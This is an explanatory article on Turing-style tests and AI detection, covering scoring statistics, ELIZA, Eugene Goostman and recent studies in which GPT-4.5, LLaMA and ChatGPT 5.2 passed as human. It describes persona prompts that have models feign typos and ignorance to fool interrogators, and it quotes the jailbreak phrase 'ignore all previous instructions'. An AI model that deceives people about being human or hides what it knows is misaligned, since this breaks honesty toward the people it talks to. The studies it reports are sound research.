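# Telling humans from AI in text, voice and image: Turing-style tests and detection methods

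## How an imitation test works and how its result is scored

In a Turing-style test, named after the British mathematician Alan Turing, a judge talks to a hidden party or examines a text, recording or picture, then decides whether the content came from a human or an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Researchers have since extended the idea from typed conversation to essays, cloned voices, photographs and video calls. They have also written detectors, programs that estimate from the content alone whether an AI system made it.

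A judge who is shown one human and one machine and asked which is which will be right half the time by guessing. A score such as "70% correct" therefore means little unless the reader also knows the test's format and how well the same judges do on an easy case.

### Turing's game and his forecast

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a game for three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y, questions them and then decides which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly and may lie, for example about the length of his hair. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can type the same thing. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator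 would choose wrongly as often as before.

All questions and answers are typed, ideally over a teleprinter. Turing chose this so that the game would test intellectual abilities and not physical ones, and a machine would not lose because it lacked skin or a voice. (Tests with cloned voices and generated faces use the voice and appearance that he excluded.) The questions can cover almost any subject. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness, Turing's term for the party being questioned, takes half a minute to answer the sum and gives 105621, but the correct total is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error, though later in the paper he expects a machine built for the game to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

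Jack Copeland, in his 2004 introduction to Turing's paper, reads the man-woman game as the baseline for scoring the machine. If men mislead interrogators in three games out of ten, a machine that does the same has matched a human impostor. Some readers have taken the game to require a machine that impersonates a woman, but Copeland thinks this unlikely because Turing later gives the part of B to a man.

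That is one of three scoring rules in use, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Under another, the machine passes if it does better than chance at convincing interrogators that it is the human. The third comes from Turing's prediction that in about fifty years, so around 2000, computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the parties correctly after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that Turing gave this figure as a prediction about machines, not as the criterion for passing. Later interpretations still often set the pass mark at 66.7 to 70%, according to *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025).

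Whether a machine passes can depend on the scoring rule. Suppose interrogators take a machine for the human in 35 of 100 games and identify it correctly in the other 65. The machine passes by Turing's forecast, because 65% is under 70%, but fails by the standard of chance, because 35% is well short of 50%. By Turing's own comparison, it passes if men pretending to be women succeed in 30 of 100 games and fails if they succeed in 40, but almost nobody runs the man-woman game to find out. A report that a machine "passed the Turing test" is therefore incomplete without the rule used. Turing also left open how many games to play and who should judge, and the customary five-minute limit comes from his forecast rather than a set rule.

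### One witness or two

In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, Turing replaced the lone interrogator with a jury. Each juror questions a single hidden witness, who is sometimes a machine and sometimes a man, and the machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jury. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing saw a weakness in this test, because jurors who feared the embarrassment of being fooled might answer "machine" every time without proper thought. Such jurors would misjudge every human witness.

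Researchers call the one-witness arrangement a two-party test. In a three-party test, as in the 1950 game, the interrogator questions a human and a machine side by side and picks which one is human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, give two reasons to expect the three-party version to be harder for the machine. One is that the interrogator can compare the machine directly with a real person. An interrogator with a single witness has to compare the answers with their own idea of how people talk, which may be wrong or years out of date.

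The other reason is the base rate, the share of witnesses that are machines. In a three-party test it is exactly half, and the interrogator knows this. In a two-party test the interrogator may not know whether machines make up one witness in ten or nine in ten, and a wrong guess biases every verdict. A cautious interrogator in a two-party test can also call every witness a machine, which is impossible in a three-party test because one of the two witnesses must be human.

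A three-party test can be scored with one number, the win rate, which Jones and Bergen define as the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. A win rate of 30% means interrogators were right 70% of the time, and 50% is chance. A two-party test needs at least two numbers, because the machine's score has to be compared with that of real people. A machine that interrogators accept as human half the time has done very well if they accept real people 55% of the time, but rather poorly if they accept real people 90% of the time. For this reason, Jones and Bergen draw a stronger conclusion from the three-party format. They argue that a machine with a high score in a two-party test is easy to mistake for a human, while one that reaches 50% against a real person is indistinguishable from a human. Strictly, that holds only for those interrogators and for conversations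 of that length.

### Separating skill from suspicion

Two rates describe a judge who labels items one at a time. The true positive rate is the share of AI items that the judge correctly labels AI. The false positive rate is the share of human items that the judge wrongly labels AI. Imagine three judges, each of whom sees 100 machine witnesses and 100 human ones, one by one:

| Judge | Machines labelled AI | Humans labelled AI | Overall accuracy | Sensitivity (d′) |
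|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 39 | 10 | 64.5% | 1.0 |
| Even-handed | 69 | 31 | 69% | 1.0 |
| Suspicious | 90 | 61 | 64.5% | 1.0 |

These judges differ only in how readily they call someone a machine. The trusting judge lets 61 machines pass as human and the suspicious judge lets 10 pass, but the suspicious judge also mistakes 61 people for machines. Counting only the machines leaves out those mistakes and makes the judges look very different.

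Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well a judge separates the two classes apart from any leaning towards one answer:

d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

Psychologists call the two rates hits and false alarms. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.90) is about 1.28. The score d′ is z(hit rate) minus z(false-alarm rate), which gives 0.5 − (−0.5), or 1.0, for the even-handed judge and 1.28 − 0.28, also 1.0, for the suspicious judge. A judge who cannot tell the classes apart has equal hit and false-alarm rates and so a d′ of 0, however trusting or suspicious the judge is.

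The formula is based on a simple model in which every witness leaves the judge with some impression of machine-likeness. The impressions from humans form one bell curve, and those from machines form another of the same width, centred d′ standard deviations higher. The judge picks a threshold and labels every witness above it AI. Lowering the threshold catches more machines but also mislabels more humans, and it doesn't change d′.

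A detector fits the same model, with a visible score in place of a judge's impression. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* explains that a large language model, the kind of program behind current chatbots, learns statistical patterns from human writing to predict the next word. To write, the program computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, selects one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Its output therefore follows the patterns that its training and instructions made likely, which a detector can look for and score.

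A detector's user can set the threshold anywhere, so researchers often report figures that do not depend on one setting. The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the area under a plot of the true positive rate against the false positive rate across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random AI item scores higher than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false positives and misses are equally common. The even-handed judge in the table mistakes 31 humans for machines and misses 31 machines, so the equal error rate is 31%.

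A detector's d′ and AUC can both make it seem more useful than it is. Under the bell-curve model, a detector with a d′ of 1.0 has an AUC of 0.76. But if a university accepts a false positive rate of only 1%, it has to set the threshold so high that the detector catches only about 9% of the AI texts.

The same model connects one-at-a-time labels to the choices in a three-party test. The interrogator now has two impressions, one from each witness, and names the more machine-like witness as the machine. The choice is right whenever the machine's impression exceeds the human's. On average it does so by d′. Each impression has a variance of 1, so the difference between two independent ones has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. Hence:

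accuracy in paired choices = Φ(d′/√2)

Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the reverse of z, and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. With a d′ of 1.0 the formula gives 76%, the same as the AUC, because both measure how often a machine outscores a human. The even-handed judge, with the same sensitivity, got only 69% right when labelling witnesses one at a time. So a difference between two-party and three-party accuracy does not by itself show that the machines have changed.

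The formula can also be used in reverse to convert a win rate into a sensitivity, d′. Turing's forecast of 70% correct corresponds to a d′ of about 0.74, and a 50% win rate to a d′ of 0. A win rate above 50% gives a negative d′, which is odd for a test of indistinguishability because it means the interrogators can distinguish human from machine to some degree but tend to mistake one for the other. The conversion assumes that the interrogator has no preference for the left or right side of the screen and forms as clear an impression of each witness as in a single conversation. The second assumption is doubtful in a live five-minute game, because the interrogator has to divide the time between two chats.

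### Why a 50% result needs a control

A perfect imitation would produce a win rate of 50%, but so would bored interrogators clicking at random, and you cannot tell the two apart from the win rate alone. Jones and Bergen raised this problem in an earlier paper, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), which criticised a large public online game for having no baseline to measure the models against. Without one, they wrote, the players might simply have been inattentive.

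To limit how much of a result could be due to random guessing, researchers can give the same interrogators a weak machine that attentive people ought to catch. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and in their five-minute games interrogators mistook it for the human 23% of the time, far below chance. Random guessers would choose ELIZA in half of games, so even if every one of those mistakes was a random guess, at most 46% of the verdicts were guesses. Many interrogators who chose ELIZA had reasons (one did not think an AI would be so rude), so the true share is probably well below that.

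As many as 46% of verdicts could still have been random, and random verdicts pull every win rate towards 50%. If attentive interrogators picked a machine as the human in 30% of games, and 46% of all verdicts were coin-flips, the published win rate would be 39%. Win rates just below 50% therefore deserve more caution than those at or above it, because guessing alone cannot raise a lower rate to 50%. ELIZA is also easy to identify, so spotting it shows that interrogators were paying attention and that the set-up worked, but not that they would notice a subtle difference.

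Small samples also make it easy to claim that interrogators cannot tell a machine from a human. The claim rests on finding no significant difference from chance, and too few games will produce that result almost regardless of the machine. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to impersonate a member of their team, and 13 of 20 friends and colleagues picked the real person over it. Guessing would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time (p = 0.26), so the result does not differ significantly from chance. But it is also compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from roughly 43% to 82%, and the researchers rightly call their rates suggestive. The same 65% accuracy over a thousand independent games would rule out guessing.

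## Imitation tests from Turing's paper to GPT-4

Few of the imitation tests staged in the seventy years after Turing's paper were controlled experiments. Most also made the task easier for the machine, by giving it a character who could plausibly talk nonsense or by keeping the judge from asking hard questions. How impressive a result is depends largely on how much easier the test made the task.

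### ELIZA and PARRY

MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum developed the first chatbot between 1964 and 1966, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. He called it ELIZA and explained how it worked in *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966), hoping that readers would stop being impressed by it.

ELIZA scans a typed sentence for keywords and picks the one with the highest rank. Each keyword has templates that split the sentence into parts, and each template has a list of replies that can be built from those parts. Suppose the user types "You are very helpful". ELIZA swaps the pronoun, which gives "I are very helpful", and tries the templates for "you" in order. The first requires the words "I remind you of", so it fails. The next requires "I are", which matches and leaves "very helpful". The reply stored with that template is "What makes you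 think I am" followed by the leftover words, so ELIZA prints "What makes you think I am very helpful" without using the meaning of "helpful". If the template matches again later, ELIZA uses the next reply on the list to avoid repeating itself.

When a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA prints a stock remark such as "Please go on", or sometimes returns to something the user typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types the single word "Bullies", and ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with the user's boyfriend making them come there. The program had stored an earlier sentence about the boyfriend and reused it because "Bullies" contains no keyword, though the reply looks like a therapist making a connection.

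Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users similarly credited the program with intelligence it lacked. Some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and Weizenbaum called this a striking form of Turing's test. But he gave no figures, and he asked what experimental design would make such a test rigorous.

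Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for this tendency to attribute human characteristics to even very simple programs. Jones and Bergen (2024) tried to measure the effect in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* by including ELIZA among their witnesses. After five minutes, 22% of interrogators judged ELIZA human. So the effect is real, but most people resist it once they know they may be talking to a machine.

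PARRY, a program from Stanford, played a patient with paranoia. It checked each of the interviewer's sentences for signs of hostility, such as an insult or a threat, and raised or lowered three numbers for fear, anger and mistrust. It then picked a prewritten sentence to suit those numbers and the topic. Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...*, had eight psychiatrists each interview PARRY and a real patient by teletype. They sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which patient was the program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right, as were 32 of the 67 computer scientists who answered the same question.

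Both groups performed at about chance level, although 41 replies are too few to rule out a true accuracy as high as 66%. But none of these judges could ask PARRY anything. Colby and Hilf did not tell the interviewing psychiatrists that one of the patients was a program, because they wanted to avoid what they considered irrelevant questions. The diagnosis of paranoia also helped PARRY, because an answer that missed the point could pass for a symptom. In one transcript, the interviewer asks why people stare at the patient, and PARRY answers "What about my looks?" Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would fail if expert judges conducted the interviews themselves.

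### The Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

In 1990, Hugh Loebner and the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts launched an annual competition for humanlike programs. It offered $100,000 for a program that passed and a few thousand dollars each year for the best entry. As Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, jurors in the first contests could discuss only one topic with each party, and the party chose the topic. The jurors then ranked the parties by how human they seemed.

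Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist won the first Loebner Prize in 1991. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", on which almost any answer is relevant, and five of the ten judges took it for a human. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber criticised restricting conversations to one topic in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1993). An interrogator who cannot change the subject loses the main advantage of Turing's open-ended questioning. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called the competition a publicity stunt that did nothing for the field and offered a prize to anyone who could stop it, which Loebner said made Minsky a co-sponsor.

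The organisers dropped the topic restriction in 1995 and adopted the three-party format in 2004. From 2010 they allowed 25 minutes of questioning, whereas early judges sometimes had less than three. Many entrants still used ELIZA's methods, along with jokes, changes of subject and answering the judge's questions with questions. In the 2008 final a program called Elbot fooled three of twelve judges. By then the organisers had made the top prize harder to win by requiring more than typed conversation, partly because, according to Temtsin and colleagues, some chatbots were getting better at the game without showing any capacity for thought. The last contest was in 2019, and nobody ever won the $100,000 top prize.

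Eugene Goostman, the runner-up to Elbot in 2008, became much more famous. Its three programmers gave it the character of a 13-year-old boy from Odesa with a pet guinea pig. One of them, Vladimir Veselov, thought that a boy of that age was "not too old to know everything and not too young to know nothing". The character's youth and second-language English also excused gaps in knowledge and bad grammar. At a 2012 contest at Bletchley Park, 29% of judges took Goostman for a human after five-minute conversations. At the Royal Society in June 2014, 33% of 30 judges did, and the organiser, Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading, announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time.

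Warwick was treating Turing's 70% forecast as a pass mark, which Temtsin and colleagues call a misinterpretation. Even on that reading, Goostman passed narrowly. It fooled ten of the 30 judges and would have missed the mark with two fewer. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 51%. Other programs had already cleared 30%. PC Therapist fooled half its judges in 1991, and a version of the chatbot Cleverbot won 59% of 1,334 votes at an Indian festival in 2011.

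Anyone who insisted on an answer could also easily see through the persona. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Goostman how many legs a camel has. It replied that the number was between two and four, maybe three, and asked about his profession. He later asked how many legs an ant has and got the same answer.

### Language models in two-party tests

Large language models made such crude evasions unnecessary, but their developers kept the personas. In 2023 the Israeli company AI21 Labs launched an online game called Human or Not. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 1.5 million people played it in the first month. Each player chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot and then guessed which it was. Messages were limited to 100 characters, so each side usually sent four or five short lines.

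The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4, and each had a persona prompt describing what kind of person to play and how to write. The developers also supplied some bots with local weather and news, delayed their replies to imitate typing, and programmed some to leave if the other player offended them. One bot played Maria, a witty production worker from Rio de Janeiro who was bad at maths, refused to answer factual questions and made spelling mistakes. Players who treated spelling mistakes as proof of humanity were therefore easy to mislead. In 26,000 conversations in which a player commented on spelling, players identified the bot only 54.7% of the time.

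Players guessed correctly in 68% of all games, in 60% of games against a bot and in 73% of games against a human. Jannai and colleagues compare the 68% with Turing's forecast, while noting that Turing allowed five minutes. The comparison also mixes two formats, because these players judged one partner at a time, whereas Turing's test has three parties. The 60% and 73% rates correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.87, and judges with that sensitivity would be right about 73% of the time in a three-party test. Some human partners pretended to be bots for fun, which would have lowered players' accuracy against humans and made the real bots look better.

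Jones and Bergen's first study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, showed that GPT-4's success depended heavily on the persona prompt. On their public website, each interrogator questioned one witness for up to five minutes. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human in 49.7% of 855 games with the best prompt and in 6% of 18 games with the worst. The best prompt described a young, sassy and laconic person who typed in lowercase, spelled badly and did not much care about convincing anyone. One of AI21's prompts, also used with GPT-4, scored 21%. ELIZA scored 22% and the best version of the older model GPT-3.5 scored 20%, but these results come from 171 and 79 games respectively, far too few to show which did better.

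For the 2024 study, Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Some served as human witnesses, and the rest, the interrogators, each questioned one randomly assigned witness for five minutes. The language models used a revised version of the best earlier prompt. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50% and the real people 67%. The later conference version, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), added a replication with undergraduates. They judged GPT-4o, a newer model given the same prompt, human 77% of the time and real people 71%.

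The table compares the two-party results. The last column follows from the published rates, treating all interrogators in a study as a single judge.

| Test and machine | Machines judged human | People judged human | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or Not, all bots | 40% | 73% | 0.87 |
| 2023 public test, GPT-4 with best prompt | 50% | 66% | 0.42 |
| 2024 experiment, ELIZA | 22% | 67% | 1.21 |
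| 2024 experiment, GPT-3.5 | 50% | 67% | 0.44 |
| 2024 experiment, GPT-4 | 54% | 67% | 0.34 |
| Student replication, GPT-4o | 77% | 71% | −0.19 |

Whether GPT-4 passed in 2024 depends on the comparison. Jones and Bergen had decided in advance that a model would pass if interrogators could not identify it better than chance but could still identify ELIZA, and GPT-4 met that standard. But interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time, a statistically significant difference, so they could still tell GPT-4 from people slightly. There was no such gap for GPT-4o, at least among students given five minutes.

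### Two three-party tests that GPT-4 failed

A machine that does well when judged alone may be easier to identify when interrogators can compare it with a real person. Restrepo Echavarría ran ten three-party games with ChatGPT-4, and the interrogators identified both parties correctly in nine of them. Guessing would produce a result at least that good only about 1% of the time. When he asked how they had recognized the machine, the interrogators said, in effect, that its answers were more intelligent than the human's. Giunti (2025) objects in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* that ten games and a rigid criterion cannot fully justify the conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails the test. The ten games are enough to show that this version, set up in this way, was easy to identify, but they don't show how it would have done with a better prompt.

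Temtsin and colleagues ran a larger test at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and followed Turing's 1950 description unusually closely. They set no time limit and also ran the game with a man and a woman, which was Turing's own standard of comparison. Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games (97%), but a man pretending to be a woman in only 16 of 37 (43%). They took about 14 minutes on average when one player was the machine and about 24 when both were human.

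The machine clearly failed by Turing's comparison, since it misled an interrogator only once, while the men did so in more than half of their games. Temtsin and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and Jones and Bergen's to the absence of a time limit, and they recommend at least 14 minutes for future tests. (The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor specified two-hour interviews in their 2002 bet on the Turing test.) But Temtsin and colleagues' own analysis found no link between game length and the interrogator's success. It could hardly have found one for the machine games, because only one interrogator got it wrong.

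The prompt is at least as likely an explanation. It told GPT-4-Turbo to act as a student at the university and answer in at most two sentences of formal language with frequent grammatical errors, which is an unusual combination in chat. It also told the model to wait before answering, which a language model cannot do on its own, so the speed of the replies could have exposed it unless other software added a delay. In Jones and Bergen's public test, changing only the prompt raised GPT-4's score from 6% to nearly 50%. A single poor prompt could therefore account for most of the 97%. Both three-party tests used models now several generations old, and newer models with persona prompts have since passed a controlled three-party test.

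### Whether the test measures intelligence

Turing proposed his game as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. Many critics have denied that it can replace that question, and *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* reviews their objections. The cognitive scientist Robert French argued that the test detects only the human kind of intelligence, although other kinds surely exist. A machine could be highly intelligent and still fail because it did not resemble a person. Restrepo Echavarría's interrogators, for example, caught ChatGPT-4 because it answered too well. Jones and Bergen's best prompt avoided this by telling GPT-4 to be bad at maths and to admit that it didn't know much. The test score is a poor measure of a program's knowledge if the program can raise it by hiding what it knows.

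The computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford thought that the test distracted AI researchers from their proper work. On their view, researchers should measure particular abilities directly, just as engineers judge an aeroplane by how well it flies and not by whether it could be mistaken for a bird. This is sound advice for building useful machines. The objection has less force against people who run the test to find out whether a machine can deceive someone, because they need to measure its resemblance to a human.

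The philosopher Ned Block argued that even a perfect performance would not prove intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) he imagined a machine whose programmers had stored every sensible conversation of a given length. It would pass the test by finding the conversation so far in its memory and printing the next line. Nobody could build such a machine, because there are far too many possible conversations. Block concluded from the example that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on the answers themselves. ELIZA illustrates a similar point on a small scale, since its best lines came from Weizenbaum and the user.

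Turing had answered a related objection in 1950. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that a machine could not equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, and the same is true of another person. We credit other people with thought because of how they behave. An examiner who suspects that a student has learned a poem "parrot fashion" asks further questions about it, and Turing saw no reason to treat a machine differently.

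This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty about machines but not about people. It is weaker against Block, who asks about the mechanism rather than private feelings. When we judge other people by their behaviour, we also know that they have brains like ours and learned to talk much as we did. A language model learned from an enormous quantity of human writing, so we should expect humanlike sentences from it whether or not it thinks, which makes them weaker evidence of thought. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *The Turing Test at 75 (with ChatGPT)* (2025), accepts Turing's answer for practical purposes but requires a lifetime of performance that nobody can tell from a human's, far more than five minutes of small talk.

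Jones and Bergen conclude that passing the Turing test is neither necessary nor sufficient for intelligence and at best makes it more probable. The reasons their interrogators gave for their verdicts suggest that passing is only weak evidence of intelligence. Of these reasons, 43% concerned style, such as spelling, capital letters and tone, 24% concerned social and emotional qualities such as humour, and only 10% concerned knowledge or reasoning. Similarly, 36% of interrogators made small talk, while 13% tested knowledge or reasoning, even though those who asked about logic or maths were right 78% of the time.

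## The controlled three-party tests that language models passed

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B were the first language models to pass a controlled three-party test. Jones and Bergen reported the result in a preprint in March 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in May 2026. The models passed reliably only when prompted to adopt a persona. With that prompt, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human in 73% of its games.

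### Eight rounds on a split screen

Jones and Bergen ran the experiment twice, first with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and then with 158 online workers from Prolific. The students had a mean age of 21 and received course credit, while the online workers had a mean age of 39 and were paid. Everyone played eight rounds in random order, four as interrogator and four as a human witness.

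Interrogators saw the two chats side by side on a split screen and wrote the first message in each. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies according to the length of the messages. After five minutes, or earlier if they felt sure, interrogators chose which witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and typed a reason. They got no feedback between rounds. The median conversation lasted 4.2 minutes and had eight messages, enough for about four questions to each witness.

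The study tested six machines: GPT-4.5 and LLaMA, each with and without the persona, and two weaker controls, ELIZA and the older OpenAI model GPT-4o without a persona. Over four rounds, each interrogator judged both persona versions, either GPT-4.5 or LLaMA without the persona, and one control. The persona versions were therefore used in about twice as many games as each of the others. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

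### The win rates

| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% (74 of 107) | 76% (111 of 147) | 73% |
| LLaMA with persona | 45% (49 of 108) | 65% (90 of 139) | 56% |
| LLaMA without persona | 26% (14 of 53) | 47% (33 of 70) | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% (18 of 65) | 42% (32 of 76) | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% (11 of 60) | 27% (20 of 73) | 23% |
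| GPT-4o without persona | 17% (9 of 54) | 25% (18 of 71) | 21% |

Jones and Bergen had registered their hypotheses in advance. The main one was that the persona versions would pass, meaning that interrogators would do no better than chance against them. A stronger one was that the persona versions would win more than half their games. Both hypotheses held for GPT-4.5 in both groups. For LLaMA, the first held in both groups but the second held only among the online workers.

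The strongest result is easy to check by hand. Online workers picked GPT-4.5 in 111 of 147 games. If every verdict had been a coin-flip, the expected number would be 73.5, with a standard deviation of √(147 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 6.06. The actual number is 37.5 higher:

z = 37.5 / 6.06 ≈ 6.2

Chance would produce a gap that large far less than once in a million experiments. The paper reports a z of 5.87, which differs slightly because of the method. A standard logistic regression would test the same counts by dividing the log odds, ln(111/36) = 1.126, by their standard error, √(1/111 + 1/36) = 0.192, which gives 5.87.

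Random clicking cannot explain a win rate this far above 50%. LLaMA's pass among the undergraduates is much less certain, because 49 wins in 108 games are compatible with a true win rate of about 36% to 55%. The students may therefore have been able to identify LLaMA as often as 64% of the time. Without a persona, both models also passed among the online workers by Jones and Bergen's main criterion, but they played only 70 and 76 games.

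The models' results can also be compared with a standard other than chance. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, a revised account of the Canterbury experiment, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) again prefer Turing's comparison with men who pretend to be women. The men at Canterbury misled interrogators in 57% of games. GPT-4.5's 73% is well above that figure, and LLaMA's 56% is about level with it. The comparison is rough because the Canterbury games had different players and no time limit, but it suggests that GPT-4.5 passes by either standard.

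In a later replication by Jones and Bergen with a longer, 15-minute limit, GPT-5 and LLaMA still passed with the persona.

The undergraduates were better interrogators than the online workers, picking the human in 61% of games across all six machines, against 47%. Their advantage was large against LLaMA with the persona, but small enough to be due to chance against GPT-4.5 with the persona. The students probably did better partly because they could ask fellow students about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. Jones and Bergen had partly allowed for this by giving the models the current psychology class schedule.

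### What the persona changes

Developers train chatbots to be helpful assistants, so by default they write complete, correct and well-informed answers. Many people now recognise that style, and a persona prompt replaces it. Jones and Bergen's persona was an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Such a person might plausibly send short messages with typos and admit ignorance. Short messages give an interrogator less to examine, and admitted ignorance hides how much the model knows, as it did in the two-party tests. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models won by making humanlike mistakes, not by showing what they knew.

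The prompt without a persona still included notice that the model was about to take part in a Turing test and an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the instructions for human players, a description of the interface and recent news. It contained no advice on how to behave, and GPT-4.5's win rate was half as high as with a persona. Bergen's explanation is that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

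Temtsin and colleagues compare the persona that Jones and Bergen used in their earlier two-party study to Eugene Goostman's 13-year-old boy. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a similar complaint about the three-party result in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, arguing that success still depends largely on tricks and that ChatGPT loses to ELIZA without the persona. The claim about ELIZA is too strong. GPT-4o scored slightly lower than ELIZA, 21% against 23%, but that gap is too small to be meaningful with about 130 games each. GPT-4.5 without a persona scored 36%. Jones and Bergen found no significant difference between it and ELIZA in either group alone, but pooling the two groups gives a difference that chance would produce only about 3% of the time.

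Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some kind of instructions. A person wrote ELIZA's lines too, and a language model with no prompt would fail simply by saying it was an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no persona prompt. To pass a three-party test, a machine has to seem more human than the real person in at least half of its games, which they think superficial tricks alone cannot achieve.

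The first two replies are convincing if the question is whether someone could use a language model to pass as a person, because anyone can write a paragraph of instructions. The third is weaker, because if interrogators judge mainly by style, a stylistic trick can make them pick the machine over a real person as easily as it can fool someone who sees the machine alone.

A newer model has since written its own persona. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish in May 2026. They told the model they were organising a Turing test and asked it to suggest a prompt. The suggested prompt described a character aged 18 to 35 who lived in Finland, typed quickly on a phone, forgot details and sometimes dodged questions. It also listed typical chatbot habits to avoid, including balanced argument, textbook structure, lists, constant friendly validation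 and understanding everything too quickly. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer.

Each of the 36 people who finished the experiment questioned another participant and the model together, and saw both answers at the same time. They could ask anything and had to complete at least three rounds of questions before giving a final verdict. Seventeen verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were so uncertain that the researchers counted them as undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the judges would beat chance, because Finnish makes up little of the models' training data and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language.

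Bergen's explanation may therefore already be out of date, since this model worked out how to seem human without being told. However, the model was newer than in the San Diego experiment, and it drafted a plan before the game instead of having to improvise. Either change could explain the different result. The sample is also small. Excluding undecided verdicts, it is compatible with judges being right between about 35% and 67% of the time. The instruction about length removed one possible clue, and Segersven and Henttonen say they cannot tell how much this helped the model.

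### The questions that worked

Most interrogators in San Diego and on Prolific chatted with the witnesses. They made small talk in 61% of games, for example by asking about a witness's day or job, and explored opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked whether the witness was human in 19%, tested awareness of the situation, such as the weather or the layout of the screen, in 13%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A game could count in more than one category.

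The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense, hit keys at random, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Such messages usually baffle a person, while a model may obey them or respond too smoothly. But few interrogators tried these methods, and Jones and Bergen did not assign strategies at random. Their data therefore cannot show whether the methods improved accuracy or the interrogators who chose them were already more skilful.

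The weather and distinctively human experiences were among the least useful subjects for interrogators to ask about. People have written a great deal about being in love and feeling the wind on their face, and the models learned from that writing, so they can draw on it to answer questions that an interrogator might expect a machine to struggle with.

There was a similar mismatch between the reasons interrogators gave most often and those that led to the most accurate verdicts. They most often cited linguistic style (27%), such as a typo, and the flow of the conversation (23%). Many had only a gut feeling. Verdicts were most accurate when they were based on how directly a witness handled questions, such as whether it kept asking questions back, or on whether it lacked knowledge. One interrogator identified the human because that witness did not know something any AI should know. A lack of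 knowledge now suggests a human, whereas Turing imagined an interrogator testing the machine with chess and arithmetic. This clue fails when an AI adopts a persona that pretends not to know things.

Students asked more logic and maths questions, while online workers more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo. But the students were more accurate with all but one of the strategies, so their choice of questions does not explain their better results. They also seem to have been better at interpreting the answers.

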